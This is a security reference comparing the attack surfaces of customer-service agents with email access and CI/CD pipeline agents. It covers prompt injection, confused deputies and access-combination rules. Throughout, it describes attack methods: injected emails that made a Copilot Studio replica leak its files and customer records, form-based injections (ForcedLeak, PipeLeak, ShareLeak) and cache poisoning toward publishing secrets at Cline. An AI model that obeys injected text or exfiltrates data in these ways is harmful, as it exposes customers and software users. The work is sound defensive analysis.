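# Attack surfaces compared: customer-service agents with email access and coding agents with CI/CD access

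## What the two agents are and how they can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out. Companies now give agents work that involves reading what strangers write. A support agent reads customers' email, looks up their records, and can reply or change their accounts. A pipeline agent is a coding agent that runs inside a CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) pipeline. The pipeline automatically tests, builds, and publishes software when the code or the discussion around it changes. A pipeline agent might sort bug reports, review other people's code changes, or write its own.

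The two agents can run on the same model, and an outsider's text can steer either one, but what the outsider gains differs a good deal. Security engineers describe such differences in a threat model, which states who might attack a system, through which inputs, to reach which assets, and with what effect. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. An agent's threat model and attack surface both depend heavily on the tools, permissions and data its owner has connected to the model.

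### A model that calls tools in a loop

People have used the word "agent" to mean many things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Simon Willison (2025) defines it as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He complained that OpenAI's press material defined it more loosely, as a system that can work independently on a user's behalf, which would cover almost anything. Willison's definition is much more useful for security because it shows where outside text enters the system and where the system gets its power to act.

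A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email on its own. The agent's maker gives it a list of tools, such as "look up a customer" or "run a command", and runs it inside an ordinary program called the harness. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request with whatever passwords and permissions it has, then adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes either another request or a final answer.

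Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads and stays there for later steps, because the conversation so far serves as the agent's short-term memory. A hostile sentence that arrives in step two can still affect step nine. But every action passes through the harness, so a limit set there holds no matter what the model writes.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

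Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a carelessly built site runs them. Engineers solved this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

No such cure exists for language models, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The operator's instructions, the customer's email and the result of a database lookup all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and the model only predicts the next token. Developers can label the outside text as data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or scan incoming text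 for attacks. David C thinks some of these measures are worth taking, but they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in.

That argument about guarantees seems sound, but it doesn't establish how often an attack works on a particular model, which only experiments can settle. David C claims only that complete prevention may never come. A single failed attempt proves little, because models do not respond identically every time, as Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

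Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying fault in both, the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect the same kind of fix. The two hardly disagree about the mechanism, and any disagreement is over what the name suggests to an engineer in a hurry.

### Injected instructions and confused deputies

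Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the direct form, the attacker sends the text to the model, for instance through a company's chat window. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text into content the agent reads as part of its task. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

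An attack emailed to a support address is a borderline case between direct and indirect attacks. The sender is writing to the agent, much as a chat user would. But the operator has told the agent to process incoming mail, and the message is the material it works on, so an attack by email counts here as indirect. An attack in a bug report that a pipeline agent reads is more clearly indirect.

Willison distinguishes both forms of injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own data and their customers' data at risk.

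An agent can also do what an attacker wants without anyone injecting anything. Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

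The user filled in a field that the compiler offered, without injecting any command, and the compiler's code ran as usual. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to mark which applied to which file. A confused deputy, then, is a program that someone with less authority induces to use its authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written the debugging output under the permission the user supplied, which could not have covered the billing file because the user had no permission to write to it.

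An attacker can exploit the support agent by sending a polite email that gives a real customer's name and asks for a new email address on the account. Changing addresses is part of the agent's job, and the message doesn't try to override the operator, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would correctly let it through. The attack works because nothing has established that the sender is the customer.

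The two failures overlap. David C proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", and an injection that gets an agent to use a tool misuses the agent's authority, just as the polite request does. The remedies differ, because Hardy could stop the confusion by changing the system around his compiler, whereas David C doubts that anyone can do the same for the model. That doubt is a reason to put the check outside the model. If the account function itself confirms that the requester owns the account, it stops both the polite impostor and the injected instruction.

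### One email through a support agent

Suppose a customer writes to a shop because her parcel has not arrived, and also asks it to add her new email address to her account.

An incoming email can start a customer-service agent without an employee opening it first. *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft training course for the company's agent-building product, has students create a trigger that fires when new mail reaches a monitored inbox. When Microsoft (2024) introduced such agents, it gave a similar example of one that reacts to an arriving email, looks up the sender's details and reads their earlier correspondence. Anyone who knows the address can start the agent and choose what it reads. This makes the inbox an untrusted input, meaning any content that someone outside the organisation can write and the agent will read.

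The harness combines the message with the operator's standing instructions and gives both to the model. Those instructions might tell the model to be courteous and to check an order before answering questions about it.

The customer-service agent will probably search its knowledge files first. These are the company's own documents, such as its refund policy and delivery times. Because the company writes them, an attacker would find them hard to use. A knowledge base that pulls in product reviews or suppliers' web pages would be more exposed, because outsiders write that text.

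The model then uses a tool to look up the customer's record. The customer database holds names, addresses, orders and perhaps past messages, and is the first thing on this route that an outsider would want to steal. How much an attacker could get depends on the design of the lookup tool. A tool that returns only the record tied to the sender's confirmed address exposes one customer, while one that accepts any name or order number exposes all of them. Records can also contain text written by outsiders. If a customer once typed a note for the courier into the order form, the model may read that note months later and process it like any other text.

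The agent can also use account functions to make changes the company allows, such as cancelling an order, issuing a refund or, in this case, replacing the email address on file. Many services send password-reset links to that address, so a person who can change it can often take over the account.

The agent finishes by sending a reply, which is an outbound channel (any means by which information leaves the agent's environment). Even an agent that can reply only to the sender can leak data if it has looked up the wrong person's record, but one that can write to any address gives an attacker more options. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot that reads a spam message, gathers the private contents of its user's inbox and forwards them to the attacker. Moving private data out to an attacker is called exfiltration. An attacker could also use the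 agent's sending tool to send phishing emails, which recipients would see as coming from a sender they know.

In Copilot Studio, an event trigger can only use the credentials of the person who built the agent, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*. Microsoft shows a warning about this before publication, because people might use the agent to reach data they aren't authorised to access themselves. This closely resembles Hardy's compiler, since the agent acts on the customer's request with the builder's permission.

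### One issue through a pipeline agent

The pipeline has more parts, and most people have never seen one. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. The main line of that history is the default branch. On a public repository, outsiders can post an issue, a message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Sorting issues takes maintainers' time, so some projects have an agent review them first.

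Cline, an open-source coding assistant, did so in December 2025. It is a useful example because its agent later became the suspected way in for a real attack, and because two detailed descriptions of the set-up exist. Cline's Saoud Rizwan (2026) wrote one, *Post-mortem*, and Adnan Khan, the researcher who reported the weakness, wrote the other, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

Suppose a stranger opens an issue on GitHub reporting that a program crashes on start-up. GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, registers the new issue as an event, and a project can have an event start a workflow, which is a list of automated steps. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that labels each new issue. A pull request (a proposed change to the code) can also start a workflow. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, an issue starts a workflow only if the workflow's file exists on the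 default branch, and the run uses the latest version of that branch. The stranger therefore cannot rewrite the steps, but does control the text of the issue and when the run begins. This control matters far more when one of the steps is an agent that reads the text than when the workflow is an ordinary script that adds a label. Cline's settings let any GitHub user trigger such an agent.

The steps run on a runner, usually a virtual machine that GitHub supplies but sometimes a project's own machine. Cline's agent had a shell there, a tool that runs any command the model writes. Rizwan concludes that a model with a shell and untrusted input amounts to "giving every GitHub user shell access". This follows from the loop, in which the stranger's text can shape the model's requests and the harness runs them.

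The run acts on the repository through a repository token. GitHub creates a new token for each job (a group of steps within the workflow) and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The project can restrict the token's permissions further. Cline's token could read the code and write to issues but could not push code changes. Writing to issues includes posting public comments, so this permission also opens an outbound channel.

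A workflow may also hold secrets, which are credentials the project supplies, such as API keys or publishing tokens. A pipeline agent that calls a commercial model needs at least one, the key that identifies the project to the model's provider. In Cline's issue workflow, adnanthekhan found that this key was the only secret directly exposed. A thief could use it to run models at the project's expense, which is annoying and perhaps costly.

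The cache undermines the agent's containment, which otherwise looks fairly strong. The agent runs on a temporary machine and has only a short-lived token that cannot alter the code and one key of limited value.

Building a program means downloading other people's packages, often many of them. GitHub's *Caching dependencies to speed up workflows* recommends keeping these files in a cache so that later runs can reuse them. GitHub separates caches by branch, but a run can restore what an earlier run stored on its own branch or on the default branch. Cline's issue workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published a new version of the program every night. Anyone who could run code in the issue workflow could plant files in the cache that the nightly workflow would later restore and run. The source code would not change, so maintainers would not see the attack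 when reviewing code changes.

That second workflow, the release workflow, holds the valuable secrets. It builds the finished product and uploads it to a package registry, a public store from which other people's machines download software, such as npm for JavaScript packages. Uploading requires publishing tokens. The registries gave Cline's nightly tokens the same power as its full-release tokens, as adnanthekhan showed. An attacker with such a token can mount a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a service they already trust. Many victims would install the malicious update without choosing to, because their software updates itself. npm packages have also been able to run scripts during installation, but GitHub, which runs npm, is turning this off by default in version 12 of the npm tool.

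GitHub has since limited attacks through the cache. Under its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), announced on 26 June, a run can read the default branch's cache but no longer write to it if someone other than a project collaborator can start the run, for example by opening an issue. The rule depends on the event that starts the run, not on what the agent then reads, and scheduled runs keep full access to the cache. An agent scheduled to process the day's new issues each night would still read strangers' text while able to write to the cache.

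### The two example agents

The later comparisons use two fixed examples drawn from the systems above. The support agent can read an inbox, look up customer records, send email and change an account's email address. The pipeline agent reads issue text and has access to a shell, a repository token, a model API key and a cache that it shares with the release workflow.

| | Support agent | Pipeline agent |
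|---|---|---|
| Reads | Every email that reaches the support inbox; the knowledge files; any customer's record | The title and text of every public issue; the files in the repository |
| Holds | Access to the customer database; the right to send email in the company's name | A repository token that can read code and write to issues; a model API key |
| Can change | The email address on any customer's account | Files on the runner; issues and their comments; the cache that the release workflow restores |
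| Can send out through | Email to any address | Public comments; network requests from the shell |

Both agents have more access than a careful company would grant. The support agent can look up records other than the sender's. The pipeline agent's cache is writable, as Cline's was. On GitHub today, that requires a run triggered by a schedule or another event that GitHub trusts.

The support agent has no shell, so an attacker can only make it do what its few tools allow. The pipeline agent has no publishing token and cannot push code, but it is still one step from a workflow that can publish. Its list of possible actions is also less definite than the support agent's, because its shell can do whatever the machine and its network connection permit. The table therefore includes network requests, although nobody gave the agent a tool for making them.

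David C suggests judging lists like these bluntly, by the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the tools. The better-known rules about dangerous combinations of access, Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two, refine the same idea. They all complement least privilege, the older principle that a program should get only the access its task requires. An agent's permissions also limit the harm it can do by mistake, but this reference is about outside attackers.

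## Theory: deriving the threats from what an agent can read, reach and change

David C's test considers the worst an attacker could do with direct control of an agent's tools, without distinguishing among the agent's permissions. In 2025 Simon Willison and Meta each published a rule about which permissions become dangerous in combination. Both rules concern what an attacker could do after manipulating the model, and neither predicts how often such manipulation will succeed.

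### The lethal trifecta

Willison published the lethal trifecta in June 2025. In his account an attacker can steal data through an agent that meets three conditions:

- it has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, through any mechanism by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

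More tools allow external communication than the term suggests. A web request can carry stolen text in its URL, so Willison includes tools that load an image or show the user a link to click.

A single tool can also meet several conditions. A tool that reads email takes in whatever strangers send, and the same mailbox usually holds private messages. Willison imagines a note instructing an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them. For coding agents, he cites GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which met all three conditions because it let an agent read issues filed by strangers, access private repositories and create pull requests.

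According to Willison, when researchers report such vulnerabilities, vendors usually fix them by blocking the channel through which data could leave. This suits a chat assistant, which seldom needs to contact anyone, but a support agent is of little use if it cannot send email.

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, argues that when all three conditions are present, prompt injection becomes an authorisation bypass rather than a content moderation problem, because the attacker uses permissions that nobody gave them.

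The trifecta covers only theft, though. A support agent that moves a customer's account to a stranger's email address has not leaked anything.

### What the Rule of Two adds

Meta published the Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. Until research finds a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
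- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means writing, overwriting or deleting something outside the conversation. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

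The words "change state" extend the threats to include a stranger taking over an account. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes controlling agents through a programming language, divides the threats in much the same way. An injection that does real harm must either send private data somewhere it should not go or trigger an action outside what the agent was meant to do. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of "change state" because his own trifecta left out the other, sometimes nastier, things an attacker can do with an agent's tools.

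Meta took the name from a rule for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates that rule to 2019. It lets code have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. A Chromium programmer who needs both untrusted input and high privilege can switch to a safer language. Agent builders have no such option, because no current model separates instructions from data with certainty. If the model counts as the unsafe language, the Chromium rule would allow an agent untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. Meta's version is looser because it splits privilege into access and action, and lets an agent that reads untrusted input have one of them.

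### What Email-Bot and the internal coder give up

Meta offers three ways to bring Email-Bot, its hypothetical inbox assistant, within the rule. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders such as close friends, which removes property A. It could run somewhere with no sensitive data, such as a test environment, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which limits C.

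Meta's other example, the High-Velocity Internal Coder, writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure. It must reach and change some production systems, so it keeps B and C and gives up A. Meta would filter everything the agent reads by author and have people review any harmless content the filter blocks. Human approval of each action would also satisfy the rule, but developers want this agent to work at scale with few interruptions.

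The contrast comes from who writes the input and has little to do with email or code. The internal coding agent reads what colleagues write, but a pipeline agent that sorts public issues has to read what strangers write, so it can't give up A any more than a customer-service agent can.

Even the internal coder may struggle to do so. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that remote documentation and third-party code could hijack a software engineering agent. Most companies' code depends on plenty of both. Critical notes on Meta's post on the mbgsec website add that most commits (saved changes to code) have no signature to prove who wrote them.

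The same notes raise the question of how to separate spam from private mail when both arrive in one inbox. This is a serious problem for the Email-Bot example. Permission to read an inbox gives an agent both A and B, so for most email agents the rule in practice limits only what they may send and change.

A support agent can therefore realistically either answer general questions from public documents, without seeing any customer's record, or investigate freely and leave the sending to a person. Two of the agents from Pylon, a support software company, investigate but cannot send a reply until someone has checked it.

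### Untrusted input and changes without private data

Soon after praising the rule, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the ability to change state. He argued that this combination can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data, and that making it an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

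Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, even if the agent reads nothing private from it. He explained that an agent without B may write and communicate freely only if it cannot reach any critical system, for example because it runs in a tight sandbox or is otherwise isolated from production. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

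Suppose a company removes every lookup tool from its support agent, so the agent can no longer read a record, but still lets it replace the email address on any account that a message names. The trifecta does not cover this agent, because it can't read any data worth stealing. On the reading Willison criticised, the agent has only A and C. Ayzenberg's reading rightly requires supervision, because it treats the account system as sensitive, which gives the agent all three properties.

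It also makes the rule harder to apply. A developer can find the private data by listing what the agent reads, but to find the sensitive systems, they must know the purpose of everything the agent can write to and who will use it later. Few people would have listed Cline's build cache, which held downloaded packages, as a sensitive system. Willison's complaint about lost simplicity is still partly valid.

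### The limits of the rule

Meta warns that its rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or milder results of injection such as false information in a reply. A design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it. Meta also concedes that some valuable uses will not fit the rule, such as background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. A support agent that answers mail overnight and a pipeline agent that sorts issues as they arrive are both background processes.

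Meta allows an agent to start a session with open internet access and no sensitive data, then gain access to internal systems once it can no longer communicate. Any hostile text from the first stage is still in the context, so the defence depends entirely on that restriction. Meta's example mentions only communication, but C also includes changes of state, so the restriction should cover those too.

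Starting a new session does not guarantee that an attack has ended, either. In its case study of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, *ASTELD* describes how an attacker could alter the agent's memory files so that the attack survives a restart. The mbgsec notes include the question of whether "state" in property C covers an agent's own memory, and it has to for any agent that keeps notes between sessions.

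The rule also applies only until software can reliably detect and refuse injections. Anthropic suggested in August 2026 that its coding agent was close to this. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports that an outside firm made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios and that none succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the agent's automatic safety check. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on one of those models with the same check switched on. A reader pointed out that the model ran a file it should not have trusted but never obeyed instructions from the hostile page, so the attack was not a classic injection.

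This distinction affects when the rule can safely expire, because an owner who dropped it as soon as injection was solved would leave the support agent open to a polite impostor who doesn't use injection.

### The two agents side by side

A complete threat model needs more than three yes-or-no properties. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates what can reach the agent from what the affected process can reach afterwards. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) draws a similar distinction in older security terms: an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Course slides from UT Austin apply this to coding agents. They list pull requests, dependencies and stale files among the sources, and secrets, source history and the owner's time and budget among the assets at risk.

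The table applies these ideas to the two example agents and adds what happens after an attack. The last two rows are judgements based on each system's design.

| | Support agent | Pipeline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Anyone who knows the support address; anyone whose text ends up in a customer record | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| What an attempt costs | One email | One account and one issue, which the public can read |
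| Private assets in reach | Every customer's record; other people's messages in the inbox | The model API key; the repository token; indirectly, the release workflow's publishing tokens |
| Outbound channels | Replies to the sender; new email to any address | Public comments; network requests from the shell |
| What an attacker can change | The email address on any account, and so who controls the account | Issues and comments; files on the runner; the cache, and so the published software |
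| Who suffers | The customers whose data or accounts the attacker takes; the company | The project; everyone who installs the software |
| How soon someone notices | Perhaps only when a customer complains or cannot log in | Quickly for a strange public comment; perhaps only after a bad release for a planted cache file |
| Whether the owner can undo it | The company can return an account but cannot recall leaked records | The project can revoke tokens and withdraw a release but cannot undo what already ran on users' machines |

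Either attack takes almost no effort to attempt, so an attacker can fail many times and keep trying. Issues are public, unlike emails, and this deters attackers slightly. If the support agent sends a stranger's records to an attacker, the company's sent mail probably contains a copy, but it looks like any other reply, so nobody has a reason to open it.

### Counting the ways out

The reasoning about sources and sinks allows a rough count of the ways in which data can leak:

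leak paths = attacker-writable inputs × private stores × outbound channels

The support agent has one input, its inbox. It can read two private stores, the customer database and the other messages in the mailbox, and it has two output channels, a reply to the sender and a new email to any address. That gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 paths. If outsiders can also plant text in a customer record, such as the note to a courier, there are two inputs and 8 paths.

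If any factor is zero, the product is zero, which matches the trifecta's requirement that all three elements be present. Multiplying the factors assumes that a single session can combine any input with any store and any channel. If the owner splits the work between different kinds of session, the total is the sum of the paths in each kind. Suppose one kind of session can search the database and only reply to the sender, while another can search old mail and only send new messages. Each has one path, so the total falls from 4 to 2.

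Threats that change state need a separate count, which is the number of attacker-writable inputs multiplied by the number of things the agent can alter. Outbound channels are not part of this count, so closing all of them would reduce the leak count to zero but would not prevent the account change or the poisoned cache.

The leak count is useful mainly for comparing versions of one design, because two agents with the same count can carry different risks. The pipeline agent also has a count of 4, from one input (issues), two secrets (the model key and the repository token) and two channels. But its repository token expires within hours and cannot change the code, while the customer database holds every customer's address. The count also depends on how finely somebody divides the data, since a database with ten tables could count as one store or ten.

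Even there, the count can make a precaution look more effective than it is. Letting the support agent reply only to the person who wrote in is an obvious precaution, and it lowers the count from 4 to 2. But an attacker can still write from their own address, get the agent to look up another customer, and receive that customer's details in an ordinary reply.

This precaution was proposed for a different kind of email agent, the personal assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that such an assistant has the same access as its user, who therefore gains nothing by attacking it. The danger comes from third parties, and a limit on recipients keeps them from receiving the data. For a customer-service chatbot, the same paper treats the user as a possible attacker who might try to return somebody else's order. One of its remedies is to make other customers' data unreachable for the whole session.

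Limiting the support agent's lookups to the sender's own verified records removes other customers' data from the stores the agent can read. No path then leads to that data, wherever the agent can send mail. The limit has to cover searches of the old mailbox as well as the database. Verification also has to rest on more than the name in the From line, which is easy to forge. A forger may not receive the agent's reply, but could still ask the agent to change the address on the customer's account, which works without a reply.

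Limits on sending are still useful because an honest customer can unknowingly deliver an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who enters an attacker's text without knowing what it does. The chatbot looks up that customer's own data, which it is allowed to do, and puts it into a link or a remote image in its answer. When the customer clicks the link or the image loads, the data goes to the attacker, even though the reply was addressed only to the customer.

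### Indirect reach

The table lists the published software among the things an attacker can change, even though the pipeline agent has no publishing token, because the attacker can reach it through the shared cache. According to Willison, a shared cache at Cline similarly connected the issue agent to the nightly workflow's npm publishing secrets.

An agent's true permissions therefore include those of any later process that trusts what it wrote:

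reach of an agent = its own permissions + the reach of every process that trusts something it can write

The definition is recursive because each step can lead to another. The issue agent writes to the cache, the release workflow trusts the cache, and users' machines trust the release. Here, "trusts" means "acts on without checking against anything the first agent could not have altered".

The support agent has the same property. It cannot log in as a customer, but it can change the email address that password resets are sent to, so it can reach the whole account, including any payment methods and past orders.

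The later process may be another agent. Pylon considered letting its investigating agent pass a summary to a second agent, which would send the answer without human review. The company decided against it because the handover recombines all three parts of the trifecta in a way that is easy to miss. Pylon adds that a redacted summary hides an injection from the audit trail without neutralising it.

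The later process can also be a person. Beurer-Kellner et al. describe a hijacked email assistant that writes from the user's own account to ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action. A hijacked coding agent might add a reference to a malicious package, which a programmer might then install when the program fails to build.

The dispute over the Rule of Two has left out indirect reach. Ayzenberg's version is sound if B covers everything an agent can reach, but not if it covers only the agent's own credentials. The pipeline agent looks isolated if only its credentials count, because it has a temporary machine and a short-lived token. No single settings page lists an agent's reach, so someone has to trace what each writable file, field and message is for, and another team may own the connection. Almost everything is connected if traced far enough, so the useful place to stop is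 the first check that does not depend on what the agent wrote.

### Least privilege for an agent

Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two limits how much of each property an agent has. A support agent that hands every draft to a person satisfies Meta's rule even if it can read every customer's record. Under least privilege, the agent should see only the data it needs for the current message.

That is awkward for an agent because its task arrives with the input. The company does not know which customer will write next, but it can grant the agent access for one conversation at a time instead of permanent access to every customer's data. In a booking example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the agent the same access to calendars as the person it is serving, so a malicious user can learn only what they could already see. They point out that this does not protect against hostile text that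 other people have put into a calendar entry.

An agent's privileges also include how much it can give out. OpenAI compares an AI support agent with a human one who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to mislead its staff, so the payment system limits how much any customer can receive, even when the agent has been deceived.

A pipeline agent that sorts bug reports mostly needs an answer about a report, and perhaps never needs the report's text. *L3M* (2026), a proposed system for running agents, includes a design based on this. The sorting agent calls a fixed program, which gives the report to a second model with no files, no network access and no permissions. The program asks the second model one question, such as whether the report describes a fault that a recent change introduced in the parser (the part of a program that interprets its input). The program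 accepts only one of three preset words as the answer.

Three possible answers carry at most log₂ 3 bits of information, or about 1.6. A hostile report can therefore pass at most that much information per call to the agent that acts, provided that the timing of the call and any failures reveal nothing more. The report can still cause the wrong answer, and the protection disappears if the sorting agent also opens the page.

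*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a less restrictive version. A planner reads the untrusted documents and may propose actions, while a separate worker carries out authorised ones without reading the originals. The worker receives extracted fields and summaries, which are more useful than a single word and closer to the handover that Pylon rejected. The guarantee comes from a gate that checks each action, rather than from perfect cleaning of the text, so it is only as good as the gate's rules. A rule that permits address changes in general would also permit the one the polite impostor requests.

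### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality and integrity, which an attacker breaks by reading or altering, respectively, what they should not. A common summary is that support agents threaten confidentiality because they have access to customer data, while pipeline agents threaten integrity because they have access to the code.

The summary is right about each agent's most obvious asset. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes an attacker tricking a data-lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of summarizing them, which leaks data without changing any. A malicious release by a coding agent is a failure of integrity.

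The support agent's most damaging single action may well be changing a customer's address, which alters one field and discloses nothing. Refunds, cancelled orders and phishing mail in the company's name are also threats to integrity. A company that thought only about leaks might redact replies but leave the function that changes account details unprotected.

The pipeline agent does not fit either, because an attacker usually wants to steal a secret from it first, which is a breach of confidentiality. In a private repository, the code is confidential too. In a blog post about coding agents, Jesse Duffield counts the codebase as private data and adds that the original bug ticket may also contain some. A customer's complaint, pasted into a ticket along with their account details, would bring support data into the pipeline.

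Data theft can lead to unauthorized changes, and vice versa. An attacker who steals a publishing token can alter the software, and one who changes the email address on a customer's account can then read the account.

A more reliable difference between the two examples is how far one successful attack reaches. The support agent's address change gives an attacker one account, while a poisoned release can reach every machine that updates itself. An attacker could easily automate the address change for thousands of customers, but the company would find it hard to miss that many locked-out customers.

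## Researchers' demonstrations against support agents

Counting leak paths assumes that an attacker can steer the model. Researchers have to test that assumption on real products, and several security companies have done so with customer-service agents since early 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, has published one of the fullest accounts.

### Zenity's copy of a McKinsey agent

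In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Clients sent their requests to a single inbox. Without any employee's involvement, the agent read each request, looked up the client's earlier projects, picked the most suitable consultant and emailed that person the request and the background.

Tamir Ishay Sharbat's *A Copilot Studio Story* (2025) describes a simplified replica of a customer-service agent, which his company, Zenity, built as a target for attacks. Any email arriving in its inbox started the agent. It had a file listing the employee responsible for each customer account, a tool for fetching records from Salesforce (a widely used customer database), and a tool for sending email. Its instructions told it to pass each request to the right employee.

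An outsider who finds a support address doesn't know how the agent behind it is set up, so Zenity's researchers began by asking the agent. Their first email, disguised as a correction to the agent's instructions, told it to send the names of its knowledge files to an address they controlled, and it did. After a second email, the agent listed its tools and described each one. The list included a search function that Copilot Studio agents use internally.

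Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the two further emails used to steal the data. The first asked for the contents of the account file, whose name the agent had already revealed, and the agent sent the whole file to the researchers' inbox within seconds. The second told the agent to fetch customer records from Salesforce and email them out, and it did. Nobody at the imaginary company had to open a message, click a link or approve anything.

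The test file held about 10 rows, and Zenity claims that the agent could leak about 100 in one message. A heading in the post refers to the theft of the company's entire customer database, but the text below it describes dozens of records, as many as would fit into one email. At 100 rows per message, copying a database of 10,000 customers would take 100 emails, provided that each could extract a different batch, which Zenity does not report trying. Sending them would still take an attacker little effort, though 100 strange replies would give the company more chances to notice the attack.

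The replica had one attacker-writable input, two private stores and one outbound channel, which makes two leak paths by the earlier counting method. Zenity used both. The agent only had to write to the company's own staff, but its sending tool accepted any address the model supplied. A harness that refused outside addresses would have stopped both thefts without interfering with the agent's work. This precaution wouldn't work for most support agents, because they have to answer customers.

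Zenity recommends naming the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This is not possible for a shop that invites anyone to write in. It might work for a consultancy with a known list of clients, unless an attacker forges a client's address.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. The next day, Zenity found that its attack emails no longer worked. On 28 April Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty.

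Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity infers from its own testing that it was mainly a classifier, a program meant to recognise injected instructions and block them before the agent reads them. If so, the agent still had the same access as before, and a differently worded email might get through. Zenity says injection remains possible, but its post shows no attack that succeeded after the fix. Two other companies provided better evidence later in 2025, when they got data out of Copilot Studio agents by other routes.

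### Web forms that feed an agent

Strangers can write to a company through channels other than email. Many companies have a website form for sales enquiries, and software stores each enquiry in the customer database as a record called a lead. An agent that later reads the lead also reads whatever the stranger typed.

Noma Security used this route against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 under the name ForcedLeak, according to The Hacker News (2025). Capsule Security later found similar flaws in Agentforce (PipeLeak) and Copilot Studio (ShareLeak). CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both.

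| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | ShareLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | A public sales-enquiry form | A public sales-enquiry form | A comment field in a form built on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists |
| What starts the agent | An employee asks it about the enquiry | An employee asks it to review the enquiry | The submitted form |
| What the agent can read | The customer database | Sales leads, in bulk | Customer lists, with names, addresses and phone numbers |
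| How the data leaves | A web request to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Email | Email |

In both Agentforce attacks an employee started the agent, but this did not protect the company, because starting a run does not mean approving every action in it. The employee asked for something harmless, and the agent did something else as well. In PipeLeak, the employee saw no sign that data had left. The attacker has to wait for somebody to ask about the lead, but employees tend to look at sales enquiries.

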